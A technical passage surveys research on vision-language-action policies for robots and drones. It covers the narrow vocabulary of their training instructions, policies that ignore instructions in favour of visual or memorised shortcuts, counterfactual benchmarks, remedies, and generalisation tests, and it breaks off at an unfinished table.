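In all five VLA datasets, fewer than 2% of the instructions are distinct. These percentages probably exaggerate the repetition, because entries do not seem to correspond to whole demonstrations. RT-1 alone has 3.7 million entries, while all of Open X-Embodiment is usually said to have over a million trajectories. Repetition is also useful, because a policy needs to see the same command carried out from many starting positions. The absolute counts are more informative, and RT-1's 577 distinct instructions would be few for any number of demonstrations.

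RT-1's 49 words are mostly names of groceries, containers and colours, with a few verbs such as "pick", "place" and "knock". None describes speed or care, and the list does not include "not", "if" or "until". In the instruction "slow down near the person", only "near" is on the list.

The words also occur in few combinations. In RT-1, people often told the robot to pick up a banana but never to move one, and "knock" was used mostly with can-shaped objects. Across the datasets, most objects occur with fewer than ten verbs. Wanna and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on such data may eventually ignore the command, because the object in view already suggests the action.

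Commands with several steps are common, but negation and conditions are almost absent. In their introduction, Wanna and colleagues put negation at under 1% of commands. In their results, they put both negation and conditionals at under 2%. Even SCOUT, which records natural conversation, has few words describing how to carry out an action. Its speakers mostly gave directions such as "north" and "forward". They used some distances often and others, such as seven or eight, rarely, so a policy trained on their commands might handle "move seven metres" less well than "move five metres".

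Wanna and colleagues present these findings as a description of the data, and the findings do not show that narrow language causes policies to fail. They studied only the text, without checking it against images or movements, and they note that earlier work linking gaps in coverage to failures does not isolate language as the cause. A VLA also starts from a model trained on far more than 49 words. That model may have a good representation of "slowly" before it is trained on any robot data, though it still has to learn to connect the word with a movement. The audit also leaves out the large collections of 2026, some of which have much more detailed labels.

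Software can fill some of the gaps with little effort. Wanna and colleagues recommend automatic rewording, as in UAV-Flow, to add missing constructions. Rewording can add negation, because "don't pass the post on the left" is an accurate label for a flight that passes it on the right. But it can't supply a manner of flying that no pilot demonstrated. If nobody flew slowly, adding "slowly" to the label would teach the policy the wrong speed.

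### How fast the combinations multiply

Suppose an engineer wants a drone to understand 20 verbs, 50 objects, 10 spatial relations and 10 manners. Multiplied together, they give 100,000 possible instructions. Suppose also that pilots record 30,000 demonstrations, about as many as UAV-Flow has, and that each one is a random draw in which every instruction is equally likely. The probability that a given instruction never comes up is

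$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$$

About 74,000 of the instructions would therefore have no demonstration. Planning the collection so that pilots never repeated an instruction would only reduce that number to 70,000. With random draws, reducing the missing share to 5% would take about 300,000 demonstrations.

Real datasets are less even than this. An instruction that comes up a tenth as often as the average would have a 97% chance of being missing. But many combinations make no sense, such as landing quickly underneath a parked car, and an engineer can leave those out of the count.

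The same 30,000 demonstrations cover the parts of the instructions very well:

| What the data needs to include | Possibilities | Average demonstrations of each | Chance that a given one is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manner | 10 | 3,000 | practically zero |
| A verb with an object | 1,000 | 30 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| A verb, an object and a relation | 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| The whole instruction | 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |

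The missing instructions matter less if a policy can combine parts of instructions that it learned separately. Such a policy may carry out "pass the red post on the left, slowly" after learning about red posts, passing on the left and flying slowly from different flights. If every combination needs its own demonstration, no realistic number of flights will cover them all.

### Recombining what the policy has seen

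Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, tested this on a robot arm that had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied the type of fork, its position, the container, the height of the table and the table's surface. Each factor had four values, which makes 1,024 combinations. They recorded only 16, with ten demonstrations of each. Starting from a standard arrangement, they changed one factor at a time and then put it back, so the policy saw every value but never two non-standard values together.

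They then tested pairs of unusual values. The policy succeeded in 59 of 90 cases when it also trained on BridgeData V2, a large existing robot dataset, and in 28 without it. A policy that trained on BridgeData V2 but saw only the standard arrangement in the kitchen succeeded in 22. Policies therefore recombined values much better when they had both broad earlier data and deliberate variation in the new data.

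Combining two changes worked poorly when both affected the movement. The policy succeeded in only two of nine cases that combined a new fork position with a new table height, probably because each case required a grasp it had never seen. New types of fork combined well with almost everything, since the forks needed similar movements. The poor result for position and height is discouraging for drone instructions, because the route and the manner of flying both change how the drone has to move.

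Gao and colleagues also tried changing one factor at a time while keeping the earlier changes, which takes about the same effort as returning to the standard arrangement each time but produces more varied combinations. In two kitchens that the robot had never seen, the policy trained this way succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, compared with 24 for the plan that returned to the standard arrangement. A policy whose kitchen data had no variation succeeded once. When the team used BridgeData V2 only in the earlier stage of training and left it out of the final stage, successes under the better plan fell from 31 to 21.

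In simulation, when two factors had ten values each, changing the scene 20 times often gave results close to those from recording all 100 combinations. When five factors varied at once, success rates were lower, and only the plan that kept earlier changes clearly did better than choosing combinations at random.

These policies were given a goal state to reach instead of a spoken or written instruction, so the experiments show that policies can recombine physical conditions but don't test whether they can recombine words. RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark that Xiaomi's researchers used, comes closer to testing this. It covers single skills, longer tasks that the policy has practised, and new longer tasks that combine familiar skills. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at single skills, 57.1% at practised longer tasks and 32.1% at new ones.

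Another model in the same comparison, ABot-M0.6, did almost as well on single skills, at 79.4%, but scored only 7.9% on the new longer tasks. A policy that performs well on single skills evidently can't always combine them. Xiaomi's result shows that policies can get better at combining skills, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell whether Xiaomi's larger dataset was responsible.

### What additional data achieves

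Engineers with a limited recording budget can cover more places and objects or record more repetitions in the same places. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* compared these options using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs on real robots. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task, such as pouring water or putting a computer mouse on its pad, and tested it in unfamiliar rooms, with unfamiliar objects, or both. Testers scored each stage of an attempt, and the scores were scaled so that a perfect attempt received 1.

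The shortfall from a perfect score S followed an approximate power law in the number X of training environments, objects, or pairs of the two:

$$1-S \approx \beta X^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Under this law, each doubling of X removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. Extra repetitions did not follow such a law. With 16 environments and 64 objects, performance on both tasks stopped improving at about 800 demonstrations, even though the team had over 6,400. The team recommends recording in as many places as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each.

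Following this advice, four people spent one afternoon recording enough data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Across all four tasks, the policies trained on data from 32 environments succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in new places with new objects. A team with an ordinary budget can therefore train a policy to do a single task fairly reliably.

High reliability would take much more data. For the mouse task, the fitted law predicts that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs of environments and objects, about 37 times the 32 that gave a score of 0.93. The researchers have not tested this prediction, and each of their curves is fitted to only six points. They also did not study whether one policy can learn many instructions. With 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, 1,000 verb-object combinations would need 1.6 million demonstrations if learning one combination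 did not help with any other.

Xiaomi's researchers studied a single policy for many tasks. They trained versions of the same model on different fractions of about 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper data, not the full 100,000. They then gave every version, including one that had no handheld data, the same further training on robot demonstrations. They report that success in unfamiliar environments rose from 26% without the handheld data to 75% with it.

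With 2,500 hours of handheld data, success rose to 53%. The remaining 17,500 hours added 22 percentage points, six of which came from the last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours. Each additional hour therefore added less, consistent with Chen and colleagues' claim of diminishing returns, but success was still rising at the end of the experiment.

The four test tasks, including storing shoes and tidying a sofa, were all in the robot demonstrations. Only the rooms and the particular objects were new, so the rise to 75% does not show that the policy could follow new kinds of instruction.

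The earlier training also meant that new tasks needed fewer demonstrations. Xiaomi's researchers fine-tuned the full model on four tasks that their own robot data had left out, including refilling a printer and loading laundry. With 36 hours of demonstrations in total, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, a successor to π0. Each model had only ten attempts per task, so the exact gap is uncertain.

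More data does not help much if the model can't use it. Allshire and colleagues trained three VLAs on the same 7,000-hour internal dataset, changing only how the image-and-text model passed information to the part that produces actions. The three policies fully completed an average of 0%, 3.6% and 32.8% of their attempts across three tasks. An engineer who had tried only the worst design might have blamed a lack of demonstrations.

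### What the substitutes for teleoperation lack

Handheld grippers have added more hours of recordings than any other method described here. They are cheap, and a person can carry one into a new kitchen without moving a robot. Software has also reduced the work of labelling. Xiaomi's researchers cut the recordings into short segments of equal length and used an image-and-text model to describe what changed in each one, which took about two weeks for the whole collection.

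These recordings don't include a robot, so software has to work out the gripper's movements from the camera images, which is difficult in front of blank walls and other plain surfaces. In the experiments with pouring and mouse placement, about 10% of the recordings were unusable, and the rest contained small errors. A person's arm can also make movements that a particular robot can't copy. Xiaomi's researchers still needed about 10,000 hours of data in the second stage, over 7,200 of them from their own robots, to adapt the model to robot bodies and to the way people phrase requests. Their automatic descriptions cover changes in the scene, so they may leave out whether the person worked gently or in a hurry.

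Video of people using their bare hands requires even less equipment. It shows a wide range of tasks and homes, but it contains no robot actions to copy. Engineers have to estimate how the hands moved and convert that into gripper movements, though a gripper has a different shape and usually fewer fingers. The video also doesn't record how hard the person squeezed. Such recordings made up only a small part of Qwen-VLA's training mixture.

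Neither substitute has an obvious equivalent for drones. Images from someone walking between two posts with a camera might help a policy learn what "between" looks like, but they would not show how an aircraft drifts in the wind or how early it has to brake.

Drone researchers therefore rely more on simulation, which can produce flights without pilots or crashes. Wang and colleagues found that their simulator differed from reality in how things looked and how the drone responded to control. In 2025 they used its data mainly for testing in virtual environments. Yang and colleagues now mix real and simulated flights in training.

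A simulator can easily change the colour of a table, but changing the table's height also requires a new robot arm movement. Gao and colleagues left table height out of their simulated experiments because demonstrations that adapt to it are hard to generate automatically. A person can teleoperate the simulated robot instead, as Allshire and colleagues did for 400 hours, but this requires much of the labour that simulation was supposed to save.

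Simulated demonstrations can also leave out what a human pilot would do without being told. Wang and colleagues generated some of their simulated flights with rules that used the exact positions of the drone and its target. A rule for passing to the left of a post can produce thousands of correct flights, but the drone will pass any bystander at full speed in all of them unless the programmer also writes a rule about people.

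## Policies that succeed without using the instruction

Suppose that all the recordings from one yard show the same route, left of the first post and right of the second, with a label that describes it. A policy can reproduce these flights by learning to fly this route whenever it sees the two posts. It would do well in any test that paired the yard with the same route, but it would still fly that route if someone told it to pass both posts on the right. Such a policy uses a visual shortcut, choosing its actions from the scene alone, because the scene nearly determined the instruction in training.

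"Pass both posts on the right" is a counterfactual instruction in this yard, meaning one that is feasible in the scene but differs from the instruction paired with it in training. The drone may get it wrong because the policy relies on a shortcut, because the network has no usable representation of "right", or because the policy can't fly the new route.

Experimenters can check whether a policy failed to encode a changed instruction or lacked the skill to follow it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. The probes accurately recovered the object named in a changed instruction, so the network had encoded the word, yet the robots mostly picked up the object that training had paired with the scene. To rule out a missing skill, experimenters can record which object the gripper approaches separately from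 whether the robot completes the task, or limit the test to movements the policy has practised.

### How little it costs to ignore the words

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, use information theory to explain why the SFT loss tolerates this shortcut. Let *v* be the image, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action. The entropy H(ℓ | v) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the instruction after seeing the image. Then

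$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\;=\;I(a;\ell\mid v)\;=\;H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\;\le\;H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side is how much access to the instruction reduces the lowest average loss a policy can reach. This equals the mutual information I(a; ℓ | v), which is the information the instruction adds about the action once the image is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the information the action adds about the instruction. That can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known, which gives the inequality.

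If 95% of the demonstrations in the yard carry one instruction and 5% carry another, the bound is

$$0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.95}+0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05}\approx 0.07+0.22=0.29\text{ bits}$$

or about 0.20 in the natural-logarithm units of the SFT formula. For a policy that takes its earlier movements into account, this is the most that ignoring the words can cost over a whole episode, because once the drone has swerved, the swerve itself shows which route it is on. Over the fifty frames of the flight between the posts, the cost averages less than 0.006 bits per frame. A policy with this loss would still take the common route in 95% of flights regardless of the instruction, so it would get the rare instruction wrong 19 times out of 20.

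The bound grows when a scene leaves the instruction more open. Two equally common instructions give 1 bit, and ten give 3.3.

This proves that a policy can ignore the instruction with little increase in loss, but not that training will find such a policy, because one that uses the words can still reach a lower loss. Xu and colleagues also claim that a policy without language is simpler, since it has one input fewer, and that gradient descent from a randomly initialised action module is therefore biased towards it. They don't prove this step, and it isn't obvious what counts as simpler for a network that starts from a model already trained on text. The bound also treats each scene separately, so it leaves open whether a policy could learn what "right" means in other yards and apply it in this one.

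An explanation based only on the data can't account for differences between models. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that architectures trained on the same demonstrations differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. In its experiments, visual features associated with a task pushed the early layers towards the familiar action, and only some models corrected this in later layers.

### Training a policy without instructions

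Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how far a policy can get from images alone. They trained one version of a VLA normally and another with the instruction hidden. On 24 simulated tasks from RoboCasa, the version without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the normal one. They repeated the comparison on the four suites of LIBERO:

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
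|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has one task. In Goal, ten tasks share the same scene, and 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking a task at random. A high score on the first three suites is therefore not evidence that a policy follows instructions.

The normal version scored 97.4% on Goal after ordinary imitation training, so the SFT loss does teach a policy to use the instruction when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. Lian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can rely on standard imitation learning to solve the problem. Their derivation uses the same entropy bound, which is tight only for data in which the instruction can be inferred from the scene.

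They also trained on two varied real-robot datasets, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. The version without instructions almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data. A normally trained model with the same design had a 55.2% success rate there, which suggests that it relied considerably on the instructions.

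These experiments show what policies can do from images alone, but not whether a policy trained with instructions uses them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by removing the instruction from trained policies. All three policies still completed some tasks, but average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA by Kim and colleagues, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. Part of each drop may have occurred because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input.

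### New instructions in familiar scenes

A counterfactual instruction is a more direct test because it asks for something other than what the policy learned to do in that scene. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 such tasks, by assigning new instructions to LIBERO's existing scenes. Some instructions name an object that had only been part of the background, and others specify a different target, a longer task or an object absent from fine-tuning. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the target object and whether the robot completes the task, both for the new task and for the one the scene had in training.

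| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The low completion rates partly reflect missing skills, since policies often touched the right object and then failed. But clumsiness can't explain the last column, where the robot completed a task nobody had requested. Fang and colleagues also removed the old target from the scenes in one suite while keeping the new instructions. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, so the policies could do more of these tasks than they completed with the old target in view.

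*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 21,350 episodes. OpenVLA-OFT followed swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal, where words are the only cue to the task, but ignored them where the layout predicted the task. The entropy argument predicts this difference. With swapped instructions, π0.5 completed the newly instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's original task in 30% and neither in 42%.

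In both experiments, the new task may need a movement that the policy has rarely made. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids this problem with a coffee-making task in which the robot has to grasp one of two objects. The training data included every object and every position, but the test combined them differently. The red object was at the bottom whenever a training instruction said "red", and the test moved it to the top. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

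| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

If a policy ignored the words and always took one of the two objects, its scores for "red" and "blue" would add up to about 100%. π0.5's add up to 105%. It also often stalled, perhaps because the familiar movement for "red" pointed down while the red object was up. Being-H0.5 used the words to some extent but favoured the upper object.

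The two scores for GR00T-N1.6 add up to only 10%. The policy responded to the colour words almost every time, but it moved in the wrong direction. In training, "red" had always gone with a downward movement, and the policy moved down for "red" wherever the red object was.

### Words that trigger a memorised movement

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the reverse of a visual shortcut an instruction shortcut. To tell the two apart, they tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the requested object with another, five of the models went almost exclusively to the requested object's old position. Either shortcut could explain this, because both the scene and the instruction were paired with that position in training.

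One test kept the scene unchanged but requested a different object in it, one that had usually been somewhere else during training. A policy that relies on a visual shortcut should go to the scene's usual target, as OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies did. A policy that relies on an instruction shortcut should go to where the requested object usually was in training, even if something else is there now. π0 and its variant π0-FAST did this, as did π0.5 in most episodes.

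The entropy argument also applies to the image. If the alphabet soup is always in the same spot in the training data when an instruction mentions it, the image adds little to what the instruction already provides about where to reach. The loss then barely penalises a policy that memorises the spot.

Zhang, Li and colleagues then studied the two routes by which the instruction can affect the action in π0.5. In the first, the part of the network that processes the image reads the object's name, and the part that produces actions uses the result. In the second, the part that produces actions reads the instruction directly. When the requested object was moved, the unmodified policy reached it in 29 of 200 episodes under a strict count. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route increased it to 64. The network was evidently finding the object and using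 its location, but the direct route pulled the arm towards the memorised place. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in whole tasks. They changed the scene or the instruction in 381 trials with π0.5 and compared what the robot did with its demonstrations. In 69% of trials it carried out a familiar behaviour, either the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture. It followed the changed requirement, or nearly did, in 27% and moved incoherently in 4%. In nine trials they swapped two objects and also shifted them by ten centimetres. The arm used vision at close range to adjust to the shift every time, but it went to whichever object now occupied the familiar position.

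A drone with an instruction shortcut might respond to "pass the red post on the left" with the swerve that usually followed those words, even if the post were now ten metres further on. Training a policy to respond more strongly to language can therefore help if it ignores instructions, but can make the problem worse if it has memorised what follows each word.

### Amplifying the instruction at run time

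Fang and colleagues propose a correction, Counterfactual Action Guidance, that leaves the trained policy unchanged. At each step, the computer produces one action with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose that policy would move the drone 10 cm to the right based on the scene alone, but only 2 cm to the right with the instruction "pass on the left". The instruction shifts the action 8 cm to the left, which isn't enough. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the shift becomes 12 cm and the drone moves 2 cm to the left. A much larger ω would make the movements inaccurate.

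The action that ignores the instruction can come from the same policy, run without the instruction, or from a second policy trained on images alone. For π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, the first option raised the share of trials in which the gripper touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and the second raised it to 46.3%. The completion rate for the new task rose from 13.2% to 16.8% with the first option and to 21.7% with the second. On a real arm, the second option raised the success rate by 17.2 percentage points on average. Producing each chunk of actions took about 1.6 or 1.7 times as long, and the second policy nearly doubled the memory needed.

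These gains required no new demonstrations, so part of the problem is that the finished policy responds too weakly to words it has already processed. But the policy still failed most counterfactual tasks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the policy lacks.

Zhang, Li and colleagues retested the version without a second policy. It again raised success on LIBERO-CF, from 12.3% to 17.9% on three of the four suites. But success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%, and when they moved the alphabet soup, the arm reached it in 5 of 50 episodes instead of 21. Amplifying the whole instruction had also amplified the influence of the memorised location. Their method strengthens the instruction's effect on the action through the image and subtracts its direct effect. When objects in LIBERO's Object suite had moved, this method raised success from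 16.6% to 40.8%, but it lowered success on the original tasks by 1.5 points.

### Pretraining the action module

Xu and colleagues blame the starting point of training. In models such as π0, a separate module produces the actions, and it usually starts from random weights. They argue that it learns to rely on images first and that its early errors then damage the language abilities of the pretrained model. Their method has two stages:

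1. The action module learns to predict actions from images alone, while the image-and-text model stays frozen.
2. Engineers add new layers to the module, let it read the instruction, and train the whole network together.

The first stage deliberately produces a policy that works without language. Xu and colleagues reason that in the second stage the loss can fall further only if the network starts using the instruction. The same is true of an ordinary policy that has learned to ignore the instruction, so this argument doesn't explain why two stages should work better than one, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

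In their cleanest comparison, they trained the same network with and without the first stage and tested it on simulated picking and placing with random layouts. With the first stage, success rose from 88% to 98% for familiar objects and from 56% to 84% for unfamiliar ones. In 110 trials of a similar task on a real robot, their policy succeeded 90 times and π0.5 succeeded 63 times, though the two policies also represented actions differently.

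Results are less certain on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with moved objects and changed instructions. Xu and colleagues report that when the instruction named a different object, π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of tasks in each suite, while the best version of their model succeeded in 12% to 62%. Chen, Hou and colleagues measured 11% to 53% for π0.5 after correcting how the benchmark passes instructions to the policy, which may explain the difference. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tested both models with changed instructions, the pretrained module succeeded 30.9% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 29.6% of the time. With moved objects, π0.5 did better, succeeding 31.7% of the time compared with 18.8% for the pretrained module.

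*SCAP* (2026) objects that training on images alone can shut down connections the network needs for combining images with words, and proposes hiding random parts of both instead. Qwen-VLA's developers did the opposite of Xu and colleagues. They first trained their decoder on text without images, and they too reported an improvement. Perhaps any sensible pretraining of the action module helps, whichever input comes first.

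Lian and colleagues reduced the policy's tendency to ignore the instruction by changing the loss and keeping the same data. They added a term that rewards the network when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. This raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%.

### Changing the data and keeping the loss

If the shortcut is cheap because each scene has one instruction, engineers can make it expensive by giving each scene several. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, do this without recording anything new. They started from existing recordings of wheeled and other ground robots:

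1. Software cuts each recording into simple movements, such as turning left or going forward, and an image-and-text model writes instructions that fit the whole path.
2. At the points where one movement ends and another begins, the model proposes something else the robot could have done there, such as turning left towards a door, and names the simple movement required.
3. A small policy that knows only the simple movements produces the next eight steps.
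4. The new instruction and movement go into the dataset, attached to the original image.

The same image now appears with several instructions and actions, so H(ℓ | v) rises and a policy that ignores the instruction is penalized more. Glossop and colleagues produced 86,000 of these alternative endings. Human judges checked a sample of the counterfactual labels and rated about 70% correct. A common error was an ending that would probably have caused a collision.

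They then fine-tuned two otherwise identical VLAs by ordinary imitation, one with the alternative endings and one without. On 27 navigation instructions in offices, a kitchen and a park, they report a 27% improvement from the added data, apparently in percentage points, since they also say success roughly doubled. On a robot arm, the two policies performed about equally when the target was the only object present. With other objects on the table, the policy trained with the alternative endings succeeded twice as often. This pattern would be expected if the added data had weakened a visual shortcut, because the instruction matters only when the robot has a choice of objects.

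A few real demonstrations can also have a large effect. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on scenes that each had one common instruction, demonstrated 20 times, and two rare ones. With no demonstrations of four rare instructions, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with one demonstration of each, and in 22 with two. In the bound, two demonstrations of each rare instruction raise the uncertainty about a scene's instruction from zero to 0.82 bits. Adding guidance at run time increased the 22 successes to 30.

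None of these comparisons kept the amount of data fixed. Chen, Hou and colleagues kept it fixed when they studied the instruction shortcut, where the scenes lack variety. They recorded 400 demonstrations on a real arm with the objects in one layout, and another 400 spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different movements. With objects in new positions, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, and the policy trained on four succeeded in 30. In familiar positions, the four-layout policy did slightly worse, succeeding in 37 of 40 trials compared with 40 for the other. When they also put matching demonstrations from different layouts into the same training update, success in new positions rose to 35 of 40.

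In simulation, the full method raised average success from 36% to 59% after two objects had swapped places. The new data accounted for about 20 of those 23 points, and the pairing for the rest. Changing the data while keeping the same loss therefore produces most of the improvement, but the policy remains far from reliable.

The policy also has to be able to distinguish the alternatives visually. In an early attempt, Chen, Hou and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24% because the policy could no longer determine which movement was correct.

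The improvement was also limited to what the new data varied. In one suite, the added demonstrations changed the destination, but every instruction still named the bowl. When the instruction gave a new destination, the retrained policy went to the old one in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 before. When the instruction named a different object, the policy still picked up the bowl. Similarly, recordings from the same yard with both "left" and "right" instructions would teach a drone's policy to attend to those words, but it could still ignore "slowly" if the pilots always flew at the same speed.

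## How far trained policies carry over to new conditions

A drone that has learned to fly between the two posts may later find them painted a new colour. Someone may tell it to "slip through the gap", a phrase no annotator used, or launch it two metres to the left of any starting point in the recordings. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, sort such changes into three kinds, which they call vision, semantics and execution:

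- A change in vision alters how the scene looks but not what the robot should do. The pilot's old displacements would still take the drone between the repainted posts.
- A change in meaning (semantics) brings in an unfamiliar object or an unfamiliar way of phrasing the instruction.
- A change in execution alters the movement itself. From the new starting point, the old displacements could fly the drone into a post.

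The kinds of new conditions overlap somewhat, since an unfamiliar object often needs an unfamiliar grasp. They are still worth measuring separately, because a policy can perform well under one kind and badly under another.

### What an average score hides

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the simulated LIBERO tasks in seven ways, one at a time, and tested ten VLAs on the modified tasks. The table gives success rates for three of these VLAs. The second is a version of OpenVLA-OFT that uses only a fixed camera, with no wrist camera on the robot.

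| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| New background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| New lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Noisy images | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Moved camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| New object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
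| Average of the seven changes | 72.9% | 59.7% | 55.9% |

The last two policies have averages only four points apart, but one succeeds from a new starting pose nearly seven times as often as the other, which handles noisy images much better. The average would therefore be little help in choosing between them for a particular robot.

Moving the camera does more harm than the other visual changes, probably because the policy has learned which movement goes with which image, and a new viewpoint breaks that connection even though the correct movement is the same. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the gripper. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera and kept the wrist camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

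The relatively good results in the layout and rewording rows need careful interpretation. The layout row combines extra clutter, which hardly affected several of the models, with moving the target object, which lowered success considerably. A policy that ignores its instruction performs just as well when the instruction is reworded, so a high score in the rewording row may come from the visual shortcuts that counterfactual tests expose.

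Later models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO attempts and 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without extra training. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses each movement relative to a frame of reference chosen from the current image, instead of in fixed world coordinates. It scored 66.0% with new starting poses and 69.7% with a moved camera, far above the models in the table. It scored 98.3% under new lighting, so although all the scores have risen, they still differ widely between kinds of change.

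### Reaching for the right object and failing to move it

A policy that fails with an unfamiliar object may have misidentified it or fumbled the grasp. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks built to tell these two failures apart. The set starts from simple commands to put one object on another and adds variations, including objects missing from the fine-tuning data, reworded commands, clutter, and descriptions that need common sense, such as calling a carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable.

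Each policy made 72 attempts at each task. For each attempt, the researchers recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object (which they call "intention"), whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task.

| Policy | Came close to the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned from its released version | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
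| π0, trained on one robot dataset only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |

Fang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained image-and-text model gives a policy a sound idea of what to do, but that the policy becomes unreliable at doing it in unfamiliar conditions. The first column is only weak evidence for this, because coming near the right object once in an attempt is easy, particularly when the scene contains few objects.

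Unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap between the columns, because success depended more on which object the robot had to pick up than on whether the object had been in the training data. On the original tasks, the second version of π0 came close to the right object every time but completed only 68.1% of attempts. When both objects were new, it completed 75.7%. The policies generally grasped a drinks can, which was new, more reliably than a carrot, which was common in the data.

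In some cases, changing a carrot's destination from a plate to a keyboard or a wheel shifted the grasping rate by as much as 40 percentage points, even though the destination shouldn't affect how a gripper picks up the carrot. In these policies, one network converts the whole image directly into movement, so an unfamiliar object in one part of the scene can disturb a movement elsewhere.

### Imitation and reinforcement fine-tuning on the same task

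Liu and colleagues compared the two ways of training OpenVLA on one simulated task, in which a robot arm picks up an object and puts it on a plate. During training, the simulator used 16 table appearances and 16 kinds of object, and varied the positions of the object and the plate.

The demonstrations for SFT came from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm from the exact position of everything in the scene. Liu and colleagues trained policies on a few hundred to 64,000 demonstrations, with three random seeds for each dataset size. Success levelled off at about 16,000 demonstrations, both in training conditions and with unseen objects and tables, so they used that policy as the baseline.

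Reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenVLA began with a short warm-up on 140 demonstrations. The model then learned by trial and error using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. It received a small reward for grasping and holding the correct object and a larger one for placing it. Training took about 42 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

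The headline result is that PPO performed about as well as the best SFT policy in training conditions and 42.6% better with unseen objects and tables. In the detailed results, however, PPO was already well ahead in training conditions, scoring 93.8% to SFT's 78.1%. To account for this lead, the last two columns below divide each policy's average score by its own score in training conditions.

| Conditions | SFT | PPO | Share SFT kept | Share PPO kept |
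|---|---|---|---|---|
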